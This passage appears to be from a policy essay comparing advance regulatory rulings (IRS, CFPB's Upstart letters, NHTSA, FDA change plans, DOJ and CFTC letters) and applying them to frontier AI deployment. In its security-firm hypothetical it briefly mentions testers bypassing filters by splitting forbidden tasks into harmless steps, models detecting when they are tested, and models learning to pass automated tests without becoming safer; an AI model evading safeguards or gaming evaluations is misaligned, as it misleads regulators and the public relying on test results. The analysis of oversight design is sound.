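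Doing the deal first can even put pressure on the IRS. The taxpayer can no longer back out, so an adverse audit is likely to end in court. If the facts make the taxpayer sympathetic, the IRS may give in and wait for a better case, because losing in court would bind it in later cases.

Givati gives two reasons to ask for a ruling despite these drawbacks. A ruling protects against penalties, but a taxpayer who follows a defensible reading of the law faces little risk of them anyway. A request also lets the taxpayer threaten to drop the deal if the answer is no. The threat works only if the IRS would collect less tax from whatever the taxpayer did instead. A taxpayer who gets an unfavorable answer is worse off than one who never asked, because the officials who later examine the return will know about it.

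Givati argues from incentives and did not test the argument by surveying taxpayers. Some large companies do find rulings worthwhile, since 14 percent of the listed companies that Belnap and colleagues studied requested at least one between 2010 and 2023. That is consistent with Givati's account if these companies expected close scrutiny whatever they did, but it shows that the disadvantages do not deter every company.

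Givati also predicted that advance pricing agreements would stay rare. In these agreements, a multinational and the tax authority settle beforehand how to price trade between the company's subsidiaries. The IRS received 178 applications and signed 110 agreements in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tax Pros Wonder About Outlook as IRS Pricing Agreements Slow* (2026). The prediction has held up, though lack of demand is only part of the reason. The office that negotiates the agreements had shrunk from 126 people to 108 in a year, and it signed fewer agreements even as applications rose.

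### When the launch is public anyway

An AI developer that publicly announces a new model can't hope to escape notice as a taxpayer can, because the regulator will read about the launch the same day. Givati's simplest reason for not requesting a ruling, the low odds of an audit, therefore hardly applies to a large public service. It applies somewhat more to a restricted one, where a few customers use the model under confidentiality agreements.

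But a launch shows the regulator only that a service exists. The developer can keep its failed tests, the tricks that got past its filters and its staff's doubts inside the company, but it would have to disclose them in a ruling request. The AI developer is like the large corporation that expects an audit but hopes the auditor will overlook the awkward item, so this part of Givati's argument applies almost unchanged. Developers with bad test results are the most likely to avoid requesting a ruling.

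Developers would have less reason to avoid requesting a ruling if the law required them to report their test results whether or not they asked for one, because a request would then reveal little more. Voluntary rulings and compulsory reporting probably work better together than either does alone.

The difference between expert and inexpert officials matters less for AI, because a new regulator would probably have one small group of specialists, and the developer would face the same people whether it asked for a ruling first or waited. Precedent matters more. If the regulator lets one developer offer an unfiltered model to security firms, that developer's rivals will ask for the same terms, so the regulator has reason to be careful with the first approval.

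Refusal also harms an AI developer more than it harms most taxpayers. A taxpayer can often restructure the deal, but if a developer launches after a refusal, even in a modified form, there is a document in which officials called the original plan unsafe. If someone is later hurt, the victim's lawyers will want that document. Withdrawing the request before the decision would help only if the regulator kept no record of its view.

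A developer's threat to drop its plan, however, may be stronger than a taxpayer's. A government may badly want defenders to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software before attackers do. If the developer of a flaw-finding model won't offer it to anyone without a ruling, refusing to rule would deprive the government of that help. Such a developer also has the most to fear from hold-up, so a restricted security service is about the best candidate for a voluntary ruling in frontier AI.

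### The condition that the facts are true

A ruling protects the requester only if the request stated the material facts fully and truthfully. A fact is material if knowing it could have changed the ruling. For example, a requester would lose protection by leaving out that a filter failed a tenth of its tests, but not by misspelling a customer's name.

Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-1* (2025), the procedure for letter rulings, the taxpayer must give a complete statement of the facts and sign a declaration, under penalties of perjury, that to the best of the signer's knowledge they are true, correct and complete. A lawyer can't sign it for the taxpayer. The foreign-bribery procedure requires a similar certificate from a senior officer with operational responsibility for the conduct in question. The condition isn't peculiarly American. In Uganda, too, the taxpayer applies by submitting a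 detailed statement of the transaction, as Kahima, Rukundo and Makmot (2021) describe in *Tax Certainty?*

The IRS checks the facts in a ruling later, when it examines the taxpayer's return. Its auditor compares them with what happened and determines whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as proposed. If an important fact was wrong or missing, even because of an honest mistake, the taxpayer loses the protection of the ruling and the IRS can apply the law as if it had not issued one. A requester who lied also risks prosecution, since knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime.

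The condition puts the risk of a poor description on the person best placed to describe the facts. A corporation that plans to distribute a subsidiary's shares, for example, knows which shares it owns and what it intends to do with them.

The developer of a frontier model may not know its own product that well, and the two obvious ways for a regulator to deal with this are both poor. If the ruling becomes void whenever the model turns out to be more dangerous than the request stated, it gives the developer almost no certainty. If the ruling stands as long as the developer honestly believed what it wrote, the developer has a reason not to test the model thoroughly.

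A better rule would separate what the developer did from what it concluded. The developer would certify which tests it ran and report every result, including unfavorable ones. A false statement about the tests or their results would void the ruling from the start. The ruling would list the developer's conclusions about the model separately, as assumptions. If an assumption proved wrong, the permission would end, but the regulator would not punish the developer for having relied on the permission until then. The regulator would also have to set a minimum amount of testing so that the developer could not gain by knowing less about its model.

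### A request to serve 200 security firms

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer wants to give 200 vetted security firms access to the model without the filters that block requests for working attacks, because the firms need such attacks to prove that a flaw is real. A statute forbids any deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk" of a serious cyberattack, so the developer asks whether its plan would break that law.

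| Part of the request | What the developer should state | What neither side can know |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact weights, the standing instructions given to the model and the tools it can use | Whether the model has abilities that nobody has yet drawn out |
| Test results | Every relevant test, including failures, with who ran it and how much time and computing power they had | How well the model would do with better tools or more effort |
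| Safeguards | Which requests the system still blocks and how often testers got past it | Methods of getting past it that no tester has tried |
| Users | The names of the firms, how the developer vetted them and how many employees have accounts | Which employee will misuse an account or lose control of it |
| Monitoring | What the system records, who reads the records and how soon | How much misuse will look like ordinary security work |
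| Conditions for stopping | Which events lead the developer to suspend a firm or the whole service, and who decides | Whether the warning signs will appear before the damage is done |

Test results need particular care because a true statement about them can mislead. Suppose the system still blocks attacks on targets that a firm has no permission to test, and expert testers failed to get past this block in 300 separate attempts. If the real success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The result therefore makes a rate much above 1 percent unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rate just below 1 percent.

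Suppose each firm has 25 users who each send 20 requests a day, for 100,000 requests a day in all. If one request in a thousand is an attempt at misuse, there are 100 attempts a day, and at a success rate of 1 percent, one succeeds. A report that none of 300 attempts succeeded is therefore compatible with a successful misuse every day. This estimate also assumes that real attackers are no better than the testers, and an insider with months to experiment might do much better.

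A developer can work around some facts it can't know, such as which account will be stolen. With 5,000 accounts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is above 99 percent if the thefts are independent. The developer should therefore assume a theft and describe what the thief could do. If each account can scan at most 50 programs an hour and the monitoring staff spot unusual use within four hours, the thief could run up to 200 scans. The regulator can check both the hourly limit and the detection time.

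The developer would lose its ruling if it left out a material fact, even if every sentence in its request were true. Suppose its own staff had got past the block by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, but the request mentioned only the 300 failed attempts by outside testers. If instead an outsider first discovered the trick after launch, the developer would have hidden nothing, though an assumption behind the ruling would have turned out to be false.

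### A safety case as the statement of facts

The table gives the regulator facts, and a safety case explains why those facts should make the risk acceptable. It starts with one claim, here that giving these firms access on these terms creates no unreasonable risk of a serious attack. It then divides that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The developer might argue that only vetted people can log in, that a thief could do little before the staff noticed, and that the model won't attack targets that a firm lacks permission to attack. A regulator who doubts the conclusion can say which step fails.

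A safety case also helps to decide which facts are material. A fact is material if the argument fails when that fact is false. In this example, the claim about thieves depends on staff spotting unusual use within four hours. If staff read the records only once a week, a thief could make 8,400 scans instead of 200, and the argument fails. Tax lawyers and officials often have to reconstruct which facts a ruling depended on. With a safety case, the developer has to set out those facts beforehand, and the regulator can copy them into the ruling as conditions.

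A developer can sometimes argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm, using capability tests as evidence. That argument is always fragile, since a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The developer can't use it in this case, because the model's skill at finding flaws is the whole reason for offering it. The safety case has to rest on the users, the safeguards and the monitoring, which the regulator can inspect more directly than the model's abilities.

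The developer writes the safety case and wants a favorable ruling, so it will choose evidence that helps. The IRS partly addresses this problem in tax practice by encouraging taxpayers to discuss legal authority that goes against them. An AI regulator could go further by requiring the developer to disclose the strongest evidence against its own conclusion, then letting outside testers look for what the developer missed.

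Even if the safety case is good and the regulator accepts every fact in this request, it still has to decide whether up to one successful misuse a day is too many, because there is no agreed standard or failure rate. It should write the number it chooses into the ruling so that the developer and the next requester know what it decided.

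## What happens to a ruling when the AI system changes

A request describes a system as it is on the day the developer signs the request. In the example of the 200 security firms, the developer gave a digital fingerprint of the exact weights, and the next round of training would produce a model that the regulator had never examined. The best-documented case of this problem is Upstart, an online lending platform that received the first no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2017 and another letter in 2020. Upstart gave up the 2020 letter in June 2022 because it wanted to change its model faster than the bureau could review the change.

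### The 2017 letter and its results

Banks that work with Upstart use its model to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what interest rate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. At the time, regulators read the act as also covering unintentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate impact. Under that reading, a model was unlawful if it harmed one group disproportionately and a less discriminatory model would have served the business as well. Upstart (2020) complained, when it applied for its second letter, that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests for disparate impact but had declined to say which results would count as a violation.

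In September 2017, staff of the CFPB (2017) wrote that they had "no present intention" to recommend action against Upstart under the act over the model described in its request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason, and they listed a change to any of the product's material features as one such reason. According to the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019), the bureau had designed the programme to produce no more than three letters a year, and Upstart's was the only one it issued under the original policy.

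In return, Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. The bureau published the results in 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the traditional one, at interest rates averaging 16 percent lower. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. People with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often. Upstart built the traditional model and ran the simulations itself, and the bureau did not replicate them.

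The bureau also reported no disparities that called for further analysis under the compliance plan. But the plan's test was whether Upstart's model produced greater disparities than the traditional one, which is easy to pass if the traditional model is already unequal. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 32 of every 100 Black applicants, and a new model approves 50 and 40. The new model approves 25 percent more of each group, but Black applicants are still only 80 percent as likely as white applicants to be approved.

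Upstart kept improving the model while the letter was in force. By its own account, it had released nine major versions and many minor ones since 2014, and by 2020 the model used more than 800 variables. The model approved 27 percent more people than the traditional benchmark in 2018 and 44 percent more in 2019. Some of that increase may reflect a different mix of applicants. Even so, the result the bureau published in 2019 was for a version of the model that Upstart had already updated.

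### The 2020 letter

The CFPB issued the second letter on 30 November 2020, with a term of 36 months (CFPB, 2020). It gave Upstart much more protection than the 2017 letter had. The bureau itself, not just its staff, promised not to bring a case or make adverse findings over alleged discrimination by the model, and told Upstart that it could reasonably rely on this promise. If the bureau ended the letter early, it would not punish Upstart for what the company had done under the letter, unless Upstart had failed to comply in good faith and had seriously harmed consumers as a result.

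The bureau also required Upstart to test the model periodically for adverse effects on different groups, look for less discriminatory alternatives, and give the bureau regular technical reports and access to the software code used for this monitoring. Upstart had to notify the bureau of "significant changes" to the model before making them.

At Upstart's past rate of one major version about every eight months, a 36-month letter would cover four or five of them. Upstart had told the bureau in its application that it upgraded the model regularly and had more improvements on the way. Yet the published letter covered the model "as described in the Application" and didn't set a deadline for the bureau to respond to a notice or specify which test results would allow Upstart to go ahead. The full monitoring plan was confidential and may have been more precise, but later events suggest it didn't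 settle these points.

### The termination in 2022

On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it intended to add a significant number of new variables to the model (CFPB, 2022). The bureau replied that it needed time to evaluate them. According to the bureau's order, quoted in RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart answered that credit markets were volatile, that it had to change the model promptly and that it would probably need to make further urgent changes.

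After waiting 44 days, Upstart asked the bureau on 27 May to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended the letter three days later, Banking Dive reported. The bureau treated this as a request to terminate and granted it on 8 June. Upstart could then change the model without waiting, but it had no promise about how the bureau would treat the new version.

Factors other than slow review also contributed to the termination. In May the bureau had called its no-action programme ineffective and had set up a new office to pursue innovation by other means. If it had believed in the programme, it might have found the staff to finish the review sooner. According to the termination order, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor (2022), the bureau also feared that the public would take the letter as a finding that the model was lawful, although the bureau had never done the analysis needed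 to reach one. To sustain the letter responsibly, it would have to monitor the model more rigorously, which would take still more time.

Upstart could have kept the protection by leaving the model unchanged, but a model trained on past borrowers becomes less accurate as the economy changes. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of regulatory affairs, gave this as the reason for the request.

By then Upstart was operating on a large scale. Its partner banks had made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through its platform in 2021. When the letter ended, Upstart was no longer bound by the duties attached to it, including warning the bureau of significant changes. The bureau kept its general powers to demand information, but it lost the arrangement under which Upstart had routinely supplied test results.

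### What an independent monitor found

The law firm Relman Colfax also examined the model over the same period, as an independent monitor. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center worried that Upstart's use of borrowers' education would disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges, and Upstart agreed with them to appoint the firm. Before testing began, Upstart also stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and instead grouped them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges that mainly served one racial group.

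The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no quantitative evidence that any variables acted as stand-ins for race, national origin, sex or age. It found that Black applicants were less than 90 percent as likely as white applicants to be approved, which it treated as a gap large enough to matter. The gap appeared in data from early 2021 and again a year later, while the 2020 letter was in force. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap is not unusual in credit models and does not by itself show a violation. Under its method, however, the gap does create a duty to look for a less discriminatory model.

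The monitor looked for an alternative model and found one that would probably have been good enough for Upstart's business and would have narrowed the gap. But Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished, as Relman Colfax's third report (2022) explains. The monitor therefore recommended a method for Upstart to apply to future versions, instead of an alternative to a model no longer in use. The system changed faster than the monitor could examine it, even though the monitor had specialist expertise, access to the company's data and its cooperation.

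Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the most important one, which concerned how accurate a less discriminatory model must be before Upstart has to use it. Every accuracy score is uncertain. Say the current model scores 80 and its true performance probably lies between 78 and 82, while a fairer model scores 79. The monitor would accept the fairer model because 79 falls within that range. Upstart would compare the two models directly and reject the fairer one if the one-point difference were statistically significant. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders would rarely adopt a fairer model under such a strict test.

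### The bureau's verdict and its policy since

The CFPB ended its no-action policy on 30 September 2022. It had concluded that the policy did not promote innovation that benefited consumers and fell short on transparency and public participation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB rescinds No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox policies* (2022).

In January 2025 the CFPB (2025) brought the letters back on stricter terms. A letter would last two years but lapse automatically if the recipient changed the product so much that it no longer fitted the description, unless the bureau had approved an amendment. The bureau expected to decide on amendments within 30 days of telling the applicant that its application was complete. It said the automatic lapse was meant to guard against "bait-and-switch" tactics by firms that negotiated a letter and then changed the product.

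If the bureau had Upstart in mind, the charge is unfair. Upstart had disclosed that it changed its model often, and it gave notice of the 2022 changes before making them. The 30-day target was a better response to what had gone wrong, though the bureau could have delayed the start of the 30 days by finding the application incomplete.

The bureau withdrew the policy before anyone learned whether the new terms would work. The withdrawal came in May 2025, under new leadership, and also covered dozens of other guidance documents (Venable, *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, 2025). The bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, wrote that it was "not necessarily final" (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). The bureau does not appear to have adopted a replacement.

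The CFPB has since dealt with Upstart's original question by general rule. In April 2026 it published a rule, effective 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement. A lender in Upstart's position now has much less reason to ask the bureau for a letter, because the bureau has stopped enforcing the part of the law that made the lender's model risky.

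### Google's self-driving car

A ruling can remain valid through constant software updates if it depends on something the updates don't change. In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, how federal safety standards applied to a car it was designing without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards contained many duties and measurements that referred to the "driver", whom the regulations defined as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and Google's car would have no such occupant.

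NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied on 4 February 2016 that, for the design Google had described, the agency would treat the self-driving system as the driver because no occupant would be able to drive the car. Google could retrain the software every night without affecting this answer, because it depended on the car having no controls for a human. If Google had added a steering wheel, NHTSA would have needed to reconsider.

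The letter left the harder questions open, including how Google could prove that software met a standard written for a person. The mirror standard, for instance, is based on what a human eye in the driver's seat can see. Even with the computer counted as the driver, NHTSA had no procedure for testing whether it had an equivalent view. Other requirements left no room for interpretation. The brake standard called for a foot-operated control, which software could not use. For requirements like these, Google would need either a rule change or a temporary exemption, which the law limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

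The letter led to few cars on the road, although newspapers reported it as a breakthrough. Google's project became the company Waymo at the end of 2016 and built its taxi service on ordinary vehicles that kept their steering wheels and pedals, so it did not need the letter's answer. In 2020, NHTSA granted a small delivery vehicle made by Nuro its first exemption for a driverless vehicle without such controls. In 2022, the agency rewrote its occupant crash-protection standards to fit cars without a driver's seat. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel, certified its vehicle as compliant without an exemption. NHTSA investigated that claim and closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle.

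Both agencies answered a question about legal categories or their own intentions, but neither was ready to say how well a piece of software had to perform, and performance changes with each new version.

### How an approved deployment changes

A frontier deployment can stop matching its description even if the model isn't retrained. The developer can give the model a new tool, such as the ability to run programs on other computers, or let it work on a task for ten hours instead of ten minutes. Customers can also find new uses. For example, a security firm with permission to test its clients' websites might start testing the control systems of a water company.

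Facts outside the system also change. Attackers share ways around a filter, so a safeguard that worked in March may fail in June even if nobody has changed it. The developer then has to change the system to keep it as safe as the regulator believed it to be, and a ruling that penalised every change would discourage such repairs.

The simplest remedy is for each ruling to cover only one version of the model. Both sides then know exactly what the ruling covers, and an inspector can compare the fingerprint of the running model with the one on file, but every update needs a new ruling. A developer that updated its model monthly would need twelve rulings a year, while the CFPB had not finished reviewing one set of changes after six weeks. Version-only rulings make more sense where a developer can keep the approved version running while the regulator studies the next one. Vetted security firms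 might accept an older model for a few months if the developer could still repair its filters.

### Listing the changes that reopen a ruling

A regulator can instead let small changes pass and require the developer to come back for material ones. All three of the CFPB's formulas took this approach, but the consequences of a change differed. Under the 2017 letter, staff could revoke the letter if a material feature changed. The 2020 letter required advance notice of a significant change. Under the 2025 policy, a material change ended the letter automatically.

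Words such as "significant" leave the developer to judge its own changes, and it has an interest in finding them minor. It is better to list the changes that count. For the security service, the list could include any new weights, any new tool, a higher limit on scans and slower checking of the records. The developer could tighten a filter at once and report it afterwards, but reporting afterwards works only for changes whose effect is plain. Nobody could tell from a list of Upstart's new variables whether they would widen or narrow the gap between Black and white applicants.

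Small changes can also add up. Suppose testers can get past a block in 0.5 percent of attempts, and the developer must report any update that raises this rate by more than a tenth. Ten updates that each raise it by exactly a tenth would bring it to about 1.3 percent without requiring a report. The regulator should have the developer compare each new version with the one it originally approved, not just with the previous version.

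The clause also has to specify what happens while the regulator reviews a change. If protection lapses at once, an urgent repair may leave the developer open to legal action. If the developer must wait for an answer, a slow regulator can block changes to the product, as Upstart feared. If protection continues until the regulator objects, the public bears the risk of a bad update. The last option is reasonable for a change that the developer can reverse within hours, but it would be reckless for a release of model weights, which the developer cannot reverse.

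### Setting limits on measured behaviour

The regulator could base its ruling only on how the system behaves, regardless of what has changed. The ruling would then cover any version that stayed within stated limits, such as a success rate below 1 percent for attempts to get past the block. Upstart might have kept its letter under such terms, free to add any variables as long as approval rates for Black applicants stayed above a set fraction of those for white applicants.

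To set limits, however, the regulator has to commit to a number. Regulators had declined to do this for lending models, which was why Upstart wanted a letter. Even with three years, full data and goodwill on both sides, Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how to measure whether one model was as good as another. Frontier AI has fewer settled measures than consumer credit, where a lender can at least count who repaid.

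Testing each version also takes work. As the earlier example showed, 300 failed attempts in a row are just about enough to make a success rate above 1 percent unlikely. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers need about 3,000 consecutive failed attempts, and they have to start again for the next version. Automated testing makes this practical, but a model trained repeatedly against the same automated test may learn to pass it without becoming safer.

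A version can also pass a test by luck. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, each of which fails to block 1 percent of attempts on average, and tests each one with 300 attempts. The chance that at least one version blocks all 300 is about 63 percent. If the developer submitted only that version, the test result would be genuine but misleading. The ruling should require the developer to report the versions that failed as well.

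Limits on behaviour protect only against harms that someone thought to measure. A new version might stay below every limit on cyberattacks but be much better at helping people make weapons. The regulator therefore still needs a list of changes that require a new review whatever the test results, such as a large increase in training.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines these methods for medical AI. The maker of an FDA-cleared device must normally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that improves through retraining, this would mean repeated applications. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

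Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts. The maker describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact. The changes must not alter the device's intended use.

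The maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner, on condition that it misses no more bleeds than before on a separate set of test images. If the retrained version fails that test, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker also couldn't use the plan to teach the software to find tumours, because that would be a new use.

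The 2020 letter to Upstart already contained much of what such a plan needs. It required Upstart to document the model, test it by group and look for fairer alternatives. As far as the published terms show, it did not set a passing threshold that would have let Upstart release a new version without waiting for the bureau. With such a threshold, the bureau could have done most of its analysis in 2020, without time pressure.

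A plan for the security service might sort changes as follows. The numbers are again invented.

| Change | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|
| Stronger block on forbidden targets | Release at once and report within a week |
| More customers, up to 250 firms | Allowed if each firm passes the same vetting |
| Routine retraining of the same model | Allowed if the new version passes every agreed test and the developer reports all results |
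| Scan limit raised from 50 to 500 programs an hour | Review first, because a thief could run 2,000 scans in four hours instead of 200 |
| A new tool that lets the model launch attacks by itself | New ruling |
| A new and more capable model | New ruling, while the old model stays in service under the old one |

Plans take longer to review than a single version does, because the regulator has to judge products that don't exist yet. They also work only for changes the developer can foresee and test. The maker of a brain-scan program knows roughly what retraining will do, but a frontier developer often doesn't know what a much larger model will be able to do until after training it, so a plan can't cover the most consequential change. Requiring a fixed intended use would also mean little for a general chatbot, though it fits a service for vetted security firms well enough.

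A company may not sell most medical AI devices without the FDA's authorisation, so a maker that dislikes its change plan can't give up its clearance and keep selling the device. Upstart, by contrast, could give up its CFPB letter and keep operating, and it did so when the bureau most wanted to examine its model. A regulator that offers voluntary rulings can't prevent such exits, but it could require the developer to agree at the start to keep reporting its changes and test results for a year after giving up the ruling.

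## Whom a ruling binds and when it can be withdrawn

A firm that wants to invest on the strength of a ruling needs to know who has to honour it and for how long. The terms vary widely. Australian tax officials cannot withdraw a private ruling, but either side could end Upstart's 2020 letter early, and the US Justice Department can tell a company that it doesn't intend to sue and later decide to sue.

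### Six systems compared

| Ruling | Who is bound | May others rely on it? | Can the agency withdraw it backwards in time? | Can the requester appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC staff letter | Nobody formally, though staff usually keep their word | Sometimes, if staff allow it and the facts are substantially similar | Nothing prevents the Commission from suing over past conduct | No regular appeal, and courts have mostly declined to review letters |
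| IRS private letter ruling | The IRS, until it revokes the ruling | No | Yes, but it generally doesn't if the taxpayer met its conditions | No, but the taxpayer can dispute the tax itself in court |
| Health inspector general's advisory opinion | The health department and the requester | No | Only if the requester failed to disclose material facts | No internal appeal, but a court may review the opinion |
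| Justice Department business review letter | Nobody | No | Nothing prevents the department from suing over past conduct | No |
| Australian private ruling | The tax commissioner, once the taxpayer relies on it | No | No | Yes, to a tribunal or the Federal Court |
| French tax ruling (rescrit) | The tax administration | Only parties to the same transaction | No | Yes, to a panel of officials, but only exceptionally to a court |

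The Justice Department's letters have the least legal force. The department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* states. A letter gives the Antitrust Division's intention on the date it is issued, and the Division "remains completely free" to sue later. However, the Division has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared if the requester made full and true disclosure.

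SEC staff letters are nearly as weak. Under the SEC's 1980 release, the public may rely on them as the views of the division that wrote them, but not as the views of the Commission, which decides whether to sue. The SEC sometimes lets other firms in substantially similar circumstances rely on a letter, which is more than most agencies offer.

The IRS has to honour its rulings until it revokes them. By default, a revocation applies to every tax year still open to examination, but the agency generally does not apply it retroactively to taxpayers who relied on the ruling in good faith. In February 2026, for example, the IRS revoked a 2019 ruling on investment tax credits because it was reconsidering its position, but did not make the revocation retroactive. A taxpayer who asks for this protection has a right to a conference with the office responsible, according to the IRS's *Internal Revenue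 Bulletin* (2026).

Congress made the health inspector general's opinions binding on the health department and the requester. Under the eCFR's *Rescission, termination or modification*, the inspector general can cancel an opinion back to its original date only if the requester failed to disclose material facts fully and accurately, and can otherwise end or change it only for the future. Either way, the requester first gets a preliminary notice and a chance to respond. If the opinion ends for the future, a requester who stops the conduct it covered promptly and in good faith, within a reasonable period set by the inspector general, faces no action. Only the requester may rely on the opinion, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). A requester who disagrees with an opinion can challenge it in court. Pfizer did so over a plan to help patients pay for a heart drug, and lost in a federal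 appeals court in 2022.

### Binding rulings in Australia and France

Advice from the Australian tax office once had no more legal force than an American staff letter. The Parliament of Australia recorded that a taxpayer who followed an advance opinion risked the office later applying a different interpretation. Under rules dating from 1992, the view of the law in a private ruling binds the tax commissioner if the taxpayer relies on it, according to Austaxpolicy.

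Australian tax rulings bind the tax office but not the taxpayer. According to *When rulings are binding* (2020), from the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), taxpayers can stop relying on a ruling and take it up again later, but the commissioner can't withdraw it. The ATO's *After we give a private ruling* (2025) adds that the office can revise most rulings only if neither the taxpayer's plan nor the relevant tax year has begun. After that, it can change its position only in the taxpayer's favour. The exceptions are rulings on excise and other indirect taxes, which the office may revise at any time.

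Australians can also appeal, but Waterhouse Tax Lawyers warn that the tribunal or court can look only at the facts as the commissioner described them. If that description is wrong, the taxpayer may win or lose on facts that differ from their own. An AI developer would have the same problem if the regulator misunderstood how its safeguards worked.

French tax officials can withdraw an answer they have given a taxpayer, but only for the future. Under the tax administration's official commentary, *Garanties contre les changements de position de l'administration fiscale* (DGFiP, 2020), the answer protects the taxpayer until the day officials notify them of the withdrawal. The protection also ends as soon as the facts are no longer strictly identical to those in the request, or when new legislation makes the answer out of date, in which case officials don't have to warn anyone.

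A French taxpayer who dislikes an answer has two months to ask for a second examination. A panel of six officials conducts it, and nobody who took part in the first decision may vote. The taxpayer can ask to speak to the panel, which must answer within the same time limit as for the original request, normally three months. The panel's answer replaces the first one and is final within the administration, according to the DGFiP's *Garantie contre les changements de position de l'administration fiscale* (2018).

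Rulings are harder to challenge in French courts. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held in December 2016 that taxpayers normally can't ask a court to annul a rescrit, even though it is a formal decision, because they can dispute the tax later, according to the Tribunal administratif de Châlons-en-Champagne. *Recours pour excès de pouvoir et rescrit fiscal* (Perrotin, 2017) describes an exception for rulings that would have notable effects on the taxpayer beyond the tax bill, such as having to give up an important project. A refusal would often have that effect on an AI developer.

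Binding rulings also exist outside tax law. According to the Assemblée nationale, a French ordinance of December 2015 extended them to parts of labour and consumer law, among other fields.

### Two American withdrawals

In July 2026 the Antitrust Division invited companies to request business review letters again, after the programme had been inactive for five years. A senior official, Dina Kallay, said the letters would give companies comfort that the Division would not later challenge their plans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). Four weeks later the Division withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987.

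The letter was issued to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote their shares. In 1987 the Division said it had no current intention to stop ISS from operating, on the understanding that the firm would not advise on companies' business operations. By 2026 ISS was also selling consulting services to companies, and it and one rival together controlled more than 90 percent of the market for voting advice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm* gives both changes as reasons for the withdrawal.

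The consulting business doesn't really explain the withdrawal, because if it was outside the letter, as the department says, the letter had never protected it. The withdrawal removed whatever assurance ISS still had about its voting advice, which the letter did cover. The politics had also changed. Godoy reported for Reuters that President Trump had called for an antitrust investigation of the two firms, and a December 2025 executive order had directed several agencies to look into the industry. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) advises other companies to check that their old letters still match what they do.

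The other case went better for the requester. In 2014 staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, gave a no-action letter to PredictIt, a small non-profit market where people trade on election results. The letter set conditions, including a limit of 5,000 traders per contract. In August 2022 the staff withdrew it, said PredictIt had broken the conditions but not which ones, and told it to close all open positions.

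After the CFTC withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter, the platform's affiliates sued. American courts had always refused to review the granting or withdrawal of such letters because the letters bound nobody, according to *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*. But in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the withdrawal was a final decision open to review and was probably arbitrary (Justia, *Clarke v. CFTC*, 2023). The court treated the letter as a kind of licence, so the agency needed reasons to take it away (Carlton Fields, *Fifth Circuit Breaks From No-Action Pack*). The staff gave fuller reasons in a later letter, but the judges disregarded them as an after-the-fact justification (Brookings, *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*). In July 2025 a district court entered final judgment for PredictIt as part of a resolution in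 which the CFTC also amended the letter, PredictIt (2025) announced.

A developer in San Francisco might not get the same treatment. The Fifth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and appeals courts elsewhere had earlier treated no-action letters as informal and non-binding. *The New Frontier* argues that the Fifth Circuit was wrong, because a no-action letter is a decision not to prosecute, which courts traditionally leave to the agency.

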